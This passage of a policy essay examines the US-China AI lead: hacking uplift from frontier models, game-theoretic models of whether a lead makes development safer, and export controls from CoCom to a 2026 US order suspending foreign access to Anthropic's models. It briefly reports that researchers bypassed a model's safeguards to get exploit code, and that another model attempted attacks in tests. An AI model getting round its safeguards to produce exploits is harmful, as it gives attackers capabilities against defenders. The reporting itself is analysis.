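| Recognising ships or vehicles from a drone | Little, because the model must be small and needs the right images |
| Planning and command | Possibly, but integration, testing and trust take longer than the model gap |
| Weapons research | Possibly, though engineers still have to build and test the weapon |
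| Hacking | Probably a lot against well-defended targets |

Hacking needs less new equipment than most other military uses of a model, because the model can write and test an attack on ordinary computers. Its value also depends on the defender's model. A drone can recognize a ship equally well whichever model the ship's owner has, but a defender with a better model can fix the flaws that an attacker's model would have found. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the attacker's model can find 40 of them, and the defender's can find 60, including all of those 40. If the defender fixes them first, the attacker's model finds nothing. If the two sides swapped models, the defender would fix only 40 flaws, and the attacker could use the other 20 that its model finds.

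Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 browser attacks in the British and American tests in July. But in September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The committee concluded that a six-month lag in hacking could no longer be assumed. However, the report came five months after Mythos Preview's announcement, which is close to six and within AISI's earlier estimate of four to seven. Breaking into a defended network also takes more than building an attack on a known flaw.

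Attackers can still do damage with older models where defences are poor. The committee cites public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

In hacking, withholding a frontier model can give defenders several months to fix the vulnerabilities it finds, and a leader that stays ahead can gain that time again with each new model. But the Chinese military can already use existing models for medical records, code summaries and many kinds of image recognition, and export controls can't take those models back.

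## Does a longer lead make development safer?

A developer with a lead of several months can spend the time testing its models or building stronger ones. Amodei expects a longer American lead to make AI safer. A company that is a year ahead can stop to investigate a worrying test result, which a company with a competitor right behind it may feel unable to do. Sceptics expect the leader to use the time to move even faster. A rival that sees itself falling behind may also take more risks to catch up, and an accident with a powerful Chinese model could harm Americans too.

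Researchers have studied this disagreement with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In their race models, small changes in the assumptions can determine whether a longer lead makes development safer or more dangerous, which helps to identify what the two sides disagree about. The models can't establish how dangerous AI is.

### How a lead could pay for caution

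*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the simplest of these models. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

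Suppose all the teams know that the leader's capability is Δ above that of the next team. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that is also what winning would be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore be as careful as it likes up to the point where overtaking starts to pay:

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e

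With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 25%, and a lead of 0.4 allows 50%. These figures illustrate the argument that a longer lead allows safer development.

Δ is the leading team's distance from the next team, whatever country that team is in. If the two best American companies are a month apart and the best Chinese company is seven months behind, adding a year to the Chinese lag leaves Δ at one month. In this model, a longer national lead makes the leading company more careful only if its closest competitor is foreign, or if American companies agree not to race each other.

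### The follower that gambles

In that model, only the winner's precautions matter, so a reckless follower does no harm unless it wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), gives the follower more options. In its model, two states gain knowledge over time, partly by luck. In each period, they can wait until they understand a technology better, or deploy a version that is more powerful but more likely to cause a disaster for both.

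A follower is dangerous when it is hostile and close enough to win, but only by cutting corners. The shared risk then falls if it catches up, because it can compete without taking such large risks. A follower that is hopelessly behind gives up. When enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the risk is lower while it stays behind. So lengthening a lead from two months to seven could increase the risk, even if lengthening it to three years would reduce it. The paper doesn't say at what lengths the effect changes for AI.

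*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a simpler choice, in which each of two states either pauses work on superintelligence or races at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. For some parameter values, the leader fears disaster enough to pause, while the follower sees an opportunity and keeps racing. If both fear disaster enough, both pause. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe, although the case in which only the leader pauses gives little support to that campaign.

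### Should rivals know where they stand?

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. Capabilities in their model fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ with equal chance. A high μ means that skill matters more than skipped precautions. For two teams and a μ of 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
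| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 25% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 30% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead has no special reason to cut corners. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but the winner is seldom weak. When both teams' capabilities are public, even strong teams take risks if their capabilities are close. Which kind of knowledge is worse depends on the enmity between the teams, and the differences are small in this example.

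The result relies on a strong assumption, that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. State i beats state j with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ)))

where k is capability minus safety, as before, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If one state is ahead by 0.2, it wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6, and 98% when m is 20.

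Public knowledge leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart in capability, but to cut corners on safety if they discover they are close. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. If a small advantage hardly changes who wins, states have little reason to give up safety to get one.

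Nobody can measure m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is probably high when states are confident that progress will be fast. In 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Many leaders of AI companies now expect it within years, so by the same reasoning m is probably higher now and publishing capabilities is more likely to be dangerous.

The paper's historical cases are suggestive at best, and they are mostly about speed and spending, while its theory is about safety. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Better information might have prevented the rush. But when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October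 1957, accurate public information started a race, because the Americans could see that they were close behind.

Two extensions matter for the United States and China. If the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, both sides become less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. If autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, as the paper assumes they might, a democracy racing an autocracy chooses less safety than it would against another democracy.

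### Slowing down together

In both of these information models, states choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

The safety threshold is the level of capability that is safe to build, and it rises at a steady rate g, a fraction of full speed. If the more capable firm exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α when its own capability rises at full speed, and shrink at a smaller rate β when its rival's does. A firm is pacing if it keeps to the threshold and racing if it goes at full speed.

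In the simplest case, the risk is a constant λ per year everywhere above the threshold. Pacing is then stable if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing is stable if λ is at most (1 − g)α. As an invented example, suppose the threshold rises at half of full speed (g = 0.5), α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. Firms race if the risk is below 5% a year, and only pacing is stable if it is above 15%. Between those levels, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

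At a risk of 10%, and with future profits discounted at 15% a year, pacing is worth ten years of current profits to each of two evenly matched firms, while racing is worth less than seven. Both would rather pace, but if one always races, the other can't bring that about by slowing down alone. Faster safety research helps by lowering the risk at which racing stops being stable, from 15% to 6% if the threshold rose at 80% of full speed.

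A long lead can make the leader less careful here. With the same numbers and a risk of 6%, a leader at the threshold will pace while the follower catches up, and then pace alongside it, only if its lead is worth less than about six months of full-speed development. With a longer lead it keeps racing, because its advantage would shrink for too long before the safe period of pacing together began. The limit rises to almost three years at a risk of 10%, and above 15% the leader will pace however long its lead is.

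Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite because their model makes a different assumption about what firms want. In their model, a team gains no more from winning by a wide margin than by a narrow one, so it gives up spare capability for safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm earns more the further ahead it is. Advocates of a longer lead are in effect assuming that developers want to win and then be careful, while sceptics assume that they want to be as far ahead as possible.

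### Progress that rivals cannot see

Firms often use a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can then race unnoticed and build a lasting lead. In the example above, pacing can survive at a risk of 5.5% only if the delay is less than six months, and at 6% only if it is less than about a year. At 10%, pacing survives a delay of almost six years. Joint racing is stable with any delay.

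Openness helps in this model because firms can punish what they see, though it hurt in some of the earlier models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, track what firms are developing. METR carried out a pilot assessment of companies' internal AI agents in early 2026. However, an American evaluator inside American companies would reassure Beijing only if Beijing trusted it.

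Faster news isn't always better either. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which stopping is permanent and the rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. Quick detection makes it safer to stop first, but it also makes it less risky to keep going until the other side has stopped. In one example, with an extremely high risk of disaster and only an 8% chance that the rival is rational, two rational firms can agree to stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they never stop. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. These figures treat the model's time unit as a year and aren't estimates, but the example suggests that slightly better monitoring won't necessarily help.

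### Warnings that make a rival hurry

A safety warning can unintentionally reveal a developer's progress. Haotian Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a laboratory that has found proof of a danger, such as a model's ability to break into widely used software. A public warning lets defenders fix the software. But advanced laboratories make such discoveries more often, so a rival may take the warning as a sign that it is falling behind and start its next training run sooner.

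| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a laboratory with a dangerous finding is advanced | 0.6 |
| u | How likely that must be for speeding up to pay for the rival | 0.5 |
| K_H | An advanced laboratory's loss if the rival speeds up | 3 |
| K_L | A less advanced laboratory's loss if the rival speeds up | 1 |
| b | A laboratory's gain from giving a warning | 3.5 |
| b† | The gain at which the rival speeds up after every warning | 7 |
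| x | Share of warnings after which the rival speeds up | 0.5 |

The value of u depends on what the rival stands to gain. Suppose speeding up is worth 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it is not, and costs 5, including the extra risk now that the danger is confirmed. The rival breaks even at a 50% chance that the laboratory is advanced. When q is greater than u and b is no greater than b†, the solution is

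b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u) = 3 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 2)/0.1 = 7

x = b/b† = 3.5/7 = 0.5

If the rival never reacted, advanced and less advanced laboratories would give warnings equally often. Advanced ones would account for 60% of warnings, and the rival would benefit from speeding up. If the rival always reacted, an advanced laboratory would gain only 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 from a warning, against 2.5 for a less advanced one. Each laboratory must pay to verify and write up its finding, and it warns only when that cost is below its gain. The cost varies evenly from case to case, so advanced laboratories would warn a fifth as often as the others. They would account for 23% of warnings, so the rival would waste money by speeding up.

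In equilibrium, the rival reacts half the time. The gain is then 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 for an advanced laboratory and 3.5 − 0.5 = 3 for a less advanced one. Advanced laboratories warn two-thirds as often as less advanced ones because they have more to lose. Half of all warnings come from advanced laboratories, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and keeping to its schedule.

Rewarding laboratories for warnings can backfire. If a subsidy raised b to 5.25, both kinds of laboratory would warn 50% more often, but the rival would react three-quarters of the time. Half of the warnings would still come from advanced laboratories, so someone who looked only at the warnings would miss the faster race. In Haotian Ding's illustration, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points, and a rival's acceleration raises it by four. With those figures, the subsidy would cut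 the average reduction in risk from a warning from one percentage point to zero.

A confidential channel to defenders does better. If a private report were worth 3.2 to a laboratory and a public warning 3.5, the rival would react to only 10% of public warnings. Some advanced laboratories would report privately, and more of them would report overall.

These results depend on the rival believing that it can still catch up. If the lead were too long for that, news of progress would discourage the rival, and warnings would be safer to give. In the model, a warning reveals nothing directly about how good the AI is, whereas real announcements usually come with test scores.

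### Progress, methods and safeguards

Proposals for "sharing AI" with a rival can therefore mean very different things.

| What the leader shares | How it can lower the risk | How it can raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| How capable its AI is | Rivals who are far apart stop hurrying, and partners in a slowdown can see each other comply | Rivals who are close cut corners |
| How to build it | A follower no longer has to gamble to catch up | The leader loses the margin that paid for its caution |
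| How to make it safe | Caution costs less speed | States deploy more dangerous versions |

Armstrong and colleagues' formula shows how the last two rows differ. With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 50%. If it shares building methods that cut its lead to 0.1, the level drops to 12.5%. If it instead shares a safety technique that halves the cost of precautions for both sides, the level rises to 100%. The leader could therefore gain as much safety from giving such a technique away as from doubling its lead.

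Stafford, Trager and Dafoe are doubtful because people take more risks when risks become smaller. A state that was waiting because a technology was too dangerous may deploy it after a modest improvement in safety, which can raise the total risk. Larger improvements reduce the total risk. A technique can also belong in two rows at once, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does.

A leading state may still benefit from sharing methods for building AI if it gets something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a bargain like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower gives up the most dangerous research. Paying the follower in cash works less well, because the leader would stop paying once it was far enough ahead. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the follower can still resume the race, which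 gives the leader a reason to keep its word. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. An overwhelming American lead could therefore remove America's reason to make a deal.

States or companies could also agree to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model by having the winner pledge part of its profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives half, and the teams consider the money going to those causes 40% as bad as a disaster. The effective enmity then falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 40% instead of 25%. However, it would be hard to make a company keep such a promise after it has won, and harder still to make a state do so.

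### What leaders did with their leads

The clearest case of a developer using its lead for caution is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Mythos Preview and let selected defenders use it first. Chinese developers were months behind in hacking, which may have made the decision easier. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought a similar jump in hacking ability the same month, and in the simplest race model, a developer with so small a lead over its nearest competitor has little room for caution. Anthropic was cautious anyway, perhaps because it feared being blamed for attacks or wanted a reputation for safety, two motives that the race models leave out.

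Anthropic also restricted the model's release, which is different from slowing development. Restricting release reduces the danger of criminals using the model, but not the danger of building it at all, which is the danger in *Racing to Ruin*. In that scenario, keeping the model secret would make it harder for rivals to trust each other.

The evidence that warnings make rivals hurry is thin. Haotian Ding notes that OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing", and that OpenAI soon expanded its own programme for giving trusted users access to hacking tools. The expansion could have been a defensive measure, and it is unclear from public records whether OpenAI changed its release schedule. OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough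 elsewhere. So news of progress can make a competitor move faster, at least in mathematics. But OpenAI was responding to a rumour of success rather than a safety warning, and the case involved two developers rather than two states.

Company leaders' statements fit the middle case in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where both sides would rather pace development but neither will start. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on pacing development, and in September Amodei publicly called for pacing. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. Critics replied that government intervention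 could mainly protect the incumbents' profits. The frontier had kept rising on Epoch AI's index, so the American lead had not yet produced an obvious slowdown.

Followers seem to be less careful with releases. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launch, although the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in tests. That fits the theory that followers cut corners, but Moonshot may have had less money for safety work, or thought that a weaker model needed less of it. A better study would record how long each developer tests a finished model before release and how far ahead of its nearest competitor the developer is at the time. If the same company tests for longer when it is further ahead, the lead probably makes development somewhat safer.

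The US government has mostly treated its lead as a commercial and strategic asset. It was willing to give up part of the lead by allowing H200 sales to China. Trump objected to working with Xi on AI, saying it would hold American companies back, which is a reason to use the remaining lead to move faster. The safety accord he announced instead was voluntary, so the companies whose leaders signed it did not have to slow down for one another.

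## What restriction and sharing do to allies and third countries

America's lead over China in AI depends partly on countries that are not competing for the lead themselves. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Malaysia hosts data centres that Chinese companies rent. If the United States bans a sale and these countries don't, the buyer can often go to them instead.

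### CoCom

The Western allies had the same problem during the Cold War. From 1950 they coordinated their limits on trade with the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). By the mid-1980s its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom kept lists of weapons, nuclear goods and civilian goods with military uses, and a member usually needed every other member's consent to sell a listed item to the bloc. CoCom had no treaty, inspectors or courts, so each government policed its own exporters.

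A scandal in 1987 showed how badly CoCom's export controls could fail. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, had sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape submarine propellers very precisely. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned company, had supplied the computer controls. CoCom's rules banned the sale, so Toshiba Machine had told the Japanese government it was exporting simpler machines. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal had reported the sale to CoCom in 1985, but Japan at first found nothing wrong.

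American officials blamed Toshiba Machine's sale of machine tools to the Soviet Union for quieter Soviet submarines. The blame was partly unfair, because the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived, and the spy John Walker had told Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear them. A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, or about $15,000, over a contract worth about $17 million. The US Congress barred the company's products from the United States for three years.

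Members cheated partly because the seller's country kept all of the profit but bore only some of the harm. Suppose a sale earned one country $10 million and cost the alliance $100 million in extra defence spending, split equally among 16 members. The seller's country would pay $6.25 million and come out $3.75 million ahead, while the alliance lost $90 million overall. In practice the United States paid for much of the response to Soviet submarines, which gave the other members even more reason to cheat. Refusing a sale also achieved nothing if a company in another member country took the order, and Norwegian investigators reported that firms in France and elsewhere had made similar sales.

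Some members also disagreed with the policy. In 1982 Washington tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Siberian gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and Washington gave way within five months.

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and lets each member decide what to license, so it is of little use against a particular rival. When the United States restricted chip-making equipment in October 2022, it had to persuade the other main suppliers separately. Japan's rules took effect nine months later, and the Dutch rules almost 11 months later. Chinese companies stocked up, and in some quarters of 2023 and 2024 they bought nearly half of the machines that the Dutch manufacturer ASML sold.

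### Three classes of country

With the AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control chips worldwide through American law alone. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No cap |
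| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country up to the end of 2027 |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | Officials would normally refuse a licence |

Small orders did not count towards the cap. A tier 2 company could deploy up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if it met strict security standards and cut its supply ties with China. American companies that wanted a general authorisation to build abroad had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one tier 2 country.

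According to CSIS, the aim was to keep tier 2 countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule put at 10²⁶ operations. The cap alone would not have done that, because a country that used its whole allowance of 50,000 H100s to train one model could have performed 10²⁶ operations in about two months, with the chips running at 40% of their peak speed. A training run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would have taken almost ten months.

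The rule was also the first to control model weights. A company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but published weights were exempt. CSIS warned that the exemption gave developers in tier 2 a reason to publish their models. China could then download the weights. The control therefore mainly covered weights that their owners already wanted to keep secret, though it could have stopped a company from storing them in a poorly protected data centre abroad.

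CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most. Its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. ByteDance planned to lease 628 megawatts, so American fears about Chinese use were reasonable, but most of the capacity was for other customers. Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported American security policy, resented being placed in tier 2.

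The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule before its main obligations began, so nobody can measure how much smuggling the rule would have prevented or how many buyers it would have driven away.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected defenders. Three days later the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

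The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If so, the bypass gave China nothing it didn't already have. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and officials may have worried about what a better bypass would reveal. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the government's concern.

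On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models.

The shutdown lasted 19 days. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that CoCom restricted machines and blueprints, whereas this order restricted a running service. The Soviet shipyard could keep using Toshiba's machines after the scandal broke, but Anthropic's customers lost access to their models immediately.

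### How allies responded

The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic offered access in early June, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron thought it was good that Washington recognised the danger of such models but called its reaction "strictly nationalist", according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI on last day* (2026).

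At a meeting in France, G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. These partners could be countries or companies, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Such a scheme would help the allies it included, but Chatham House expected it to increase other countries' fears of being left without the same defences.

Other politicians wanted to depend less on the United States. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes several who wanted Europe to build its own models faster and a German member of the European Parliament who proposed pooling computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore. The European Commission had already published a plan on 3 June for an estimated €422 billion of investment over a decade, so the order did not cause it. It has not settled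 how to pay for the plan, and only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

In September, Washington again restricted an ally by asking OpenAI, Anthropic and others to stop giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute. It argued that American companies' models should first be tested for safety in the United States. Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1. Washington reversed the decision in October, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). But Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the US government still hadn't published its framework for testing models, so it was unclear whether companies could share models with foreign governments.

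### What a country can build for itself

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country except the United States and China has a realistic path to training frontier models independently. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about five megawatts. National projects also tend to rely on the suppliers they are meant to replace. About 70% of the projects in an index by the Center for a New American Security have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

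They recommend cheaper forms of independence.

| What a country controls | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Its own data centres for running open or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier switching off access |
| A model adapted to its own language and needs | Under $10 million per model | Foreign companies ignoring a small market |
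| Staff who can test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Not knowing what a model can do |

Running an open model as a fallback is affordable. The 64 chips recommended for Kimi K3 would cost about $1.7 million a year at $3 an hour each. Those chips would run one copy of the model, so a government with many users would need more. Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing the weights domestically, because a foreign government could also close the website that supplies them.

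For cyber defence, Woodward and Rogoyski judge this good enough for sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which faults to fix first, but not for stopping an attacker with a better model. A country that loses access to American models can therefore end up with weaker defences while criminals use stolen accounts or open models to attack it. But the AI-assisted attacks seen so far mostly exploited old software, default passwords and other basic weaknesses. They think a country with little money would almost certainly gain more security by fixing these weaknesses than by training a model.

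That makes June's order less dangerous than the reaction to it suggested. A country with a working fallback would have spent 19 days using AI that was several months behind. No ally can rule out a longer ban, which would do more harm, particularly if American models kept improving at hacking.

### What Washington and Beijing offer

Washington's main offer is full-stack export, meaning the sale of complete packages of AI technology. Under a July 2025 executive order, groups of American companies can propose these packages, and federal lenders can help finance them. Large deals come with political terms. The United Arab Emirates won American support for a five-gigawatt AI campus, but had to accept US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

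The United States also leads Pax Silica, an alliance that tries to build chip and AI supply chains that don't rely on China. India joined in February 2026. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that 35 countries later signed the group's Declaration on AI Opportunity. In August the State Department started a programme to speed up AI-related trade with allies (PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026).

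In November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). No EU country signed. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU governments disliked the vague definitions and feared losing some of their freedom to regulate.

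The declaration creates five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). It is therefore much weaker than CoCom, whose lists were binding in practice but still failed to stop Toshiba. Signing the declaration brought little immediate reward. As news of the signing came out on 16 November, the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries would need licences.

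China's main offer is open models, which a country can download without negotiating with Beijing. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help developing countries use AI. China describes it as open to all countries, while Pax Silica is for chosen partners. The benefit to a poor country would depend largely on whether the organisation provided computing power and training or mostly held meetings.

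| | Complete American systems | Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|
| Main attraction | The best models, with chips and support | Low cost and control over the copy |
| Main conditions | Security rules and limits on work with China | Usually few |
| What the supplying state can still withhold | Access, updates and new chips | Future models |
| What the buyer must find | Money and electricity | Chips and skilled staff |

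Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios that China often supplies the infrastructure around its models for free or very cheaply too. She fears that countries will come to depend on systems that don't work with American ones. Such dependence is plausible for software and networks, but China has few AI chips to spare. Many countries that choose a Chinese model will have to run it on American chips, so Washington will keep some influence over them.

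### How widely countries use Chinese models

OpenRouter is a service that lets programmers send requests to many AI models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its top models in 2026.

The figure is weak evidence about any particular country because it combines American and foreign users. It also measures text processed rather than money spent, so a cheap model that handles long documents can have a large share and little revenue. Most people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini don't go through OpenRouter. If OpenRouter handled 2% of the world's AI use and Chinese models had a 10% share everywhere else, their overall share would be about 11%.

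Governments' choices are better evidence of influence abroad. Singapore's national model now builds on Alibaba's Qwen, as does K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates. Both countries also signed the San Francisco Declaration. Both combine Chinese models with American chips and security ties, which suggests that a country can choose a Chinese model without joining a Chinese bloc.

It is unclear how many buyers the June order drove away. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen the day after that. Graylin and Rosenwasser call both announcements responses to the order. The timing and advertising may have been responses, but a developer cannot train and test a model like GLM-5.2 in a day. Showing that the order changed demand would require contract or usage data by country from before and after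 June.

### Strict terms or loose ones

Strict terms keep more technology away from China but give buyers a reason to go elsewhere. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country would buy 100,000 American chips on loose terms and 10% of them would end up in China. On strict terms it might buy 70,000, and 2% of those would end up there. The stricter terms would keep 8,600 chips out of China and reduce sales by 30,000, or about three and a half lost sales for each chip kept out. Nobody has measured either effect well.

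The result also depends on what the lost customers do. If they can't find other chips, the seller loses revenue but China gains no market. If they buy from Huawei, China gains customers but has fewer chips for its own developers, at least while Huawei's chips are scarce. Strict terms on chip sales therefore harm the United States less now than they would if Huawei could supply the world.

Buyers of models can switch suppliers more easily. They can download a Chinese model the same day, and supplying them doesn't leave its developer with fewer copies for others. A ban on foreign users also does little to stop distillation by companies that already use fake accounts to hide their identity. Checking customers' identities and limiting the most dangerous capabilities to approved defenders would protect American models and harm allies less than a ban would.

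Clear rules would help under either approach. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments that control frontier models to publish their criteria, consult allies in advance and keep access open for their defenders. The Diffusion Rule was strict, but companies could read it and plan. The June order applied to both allies and rivals, and took effect before anyone outside the government could prepare.

Satellite navigation shows how long the effects of such uncertainty can last. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny them in a crisis. The European Union approved its own system, Galileo, in 2002, and it began service in 2016. European phones still use GPS alongside Galileo, but the United States has lost much of its power to cut Europeans off from satellite navigation.
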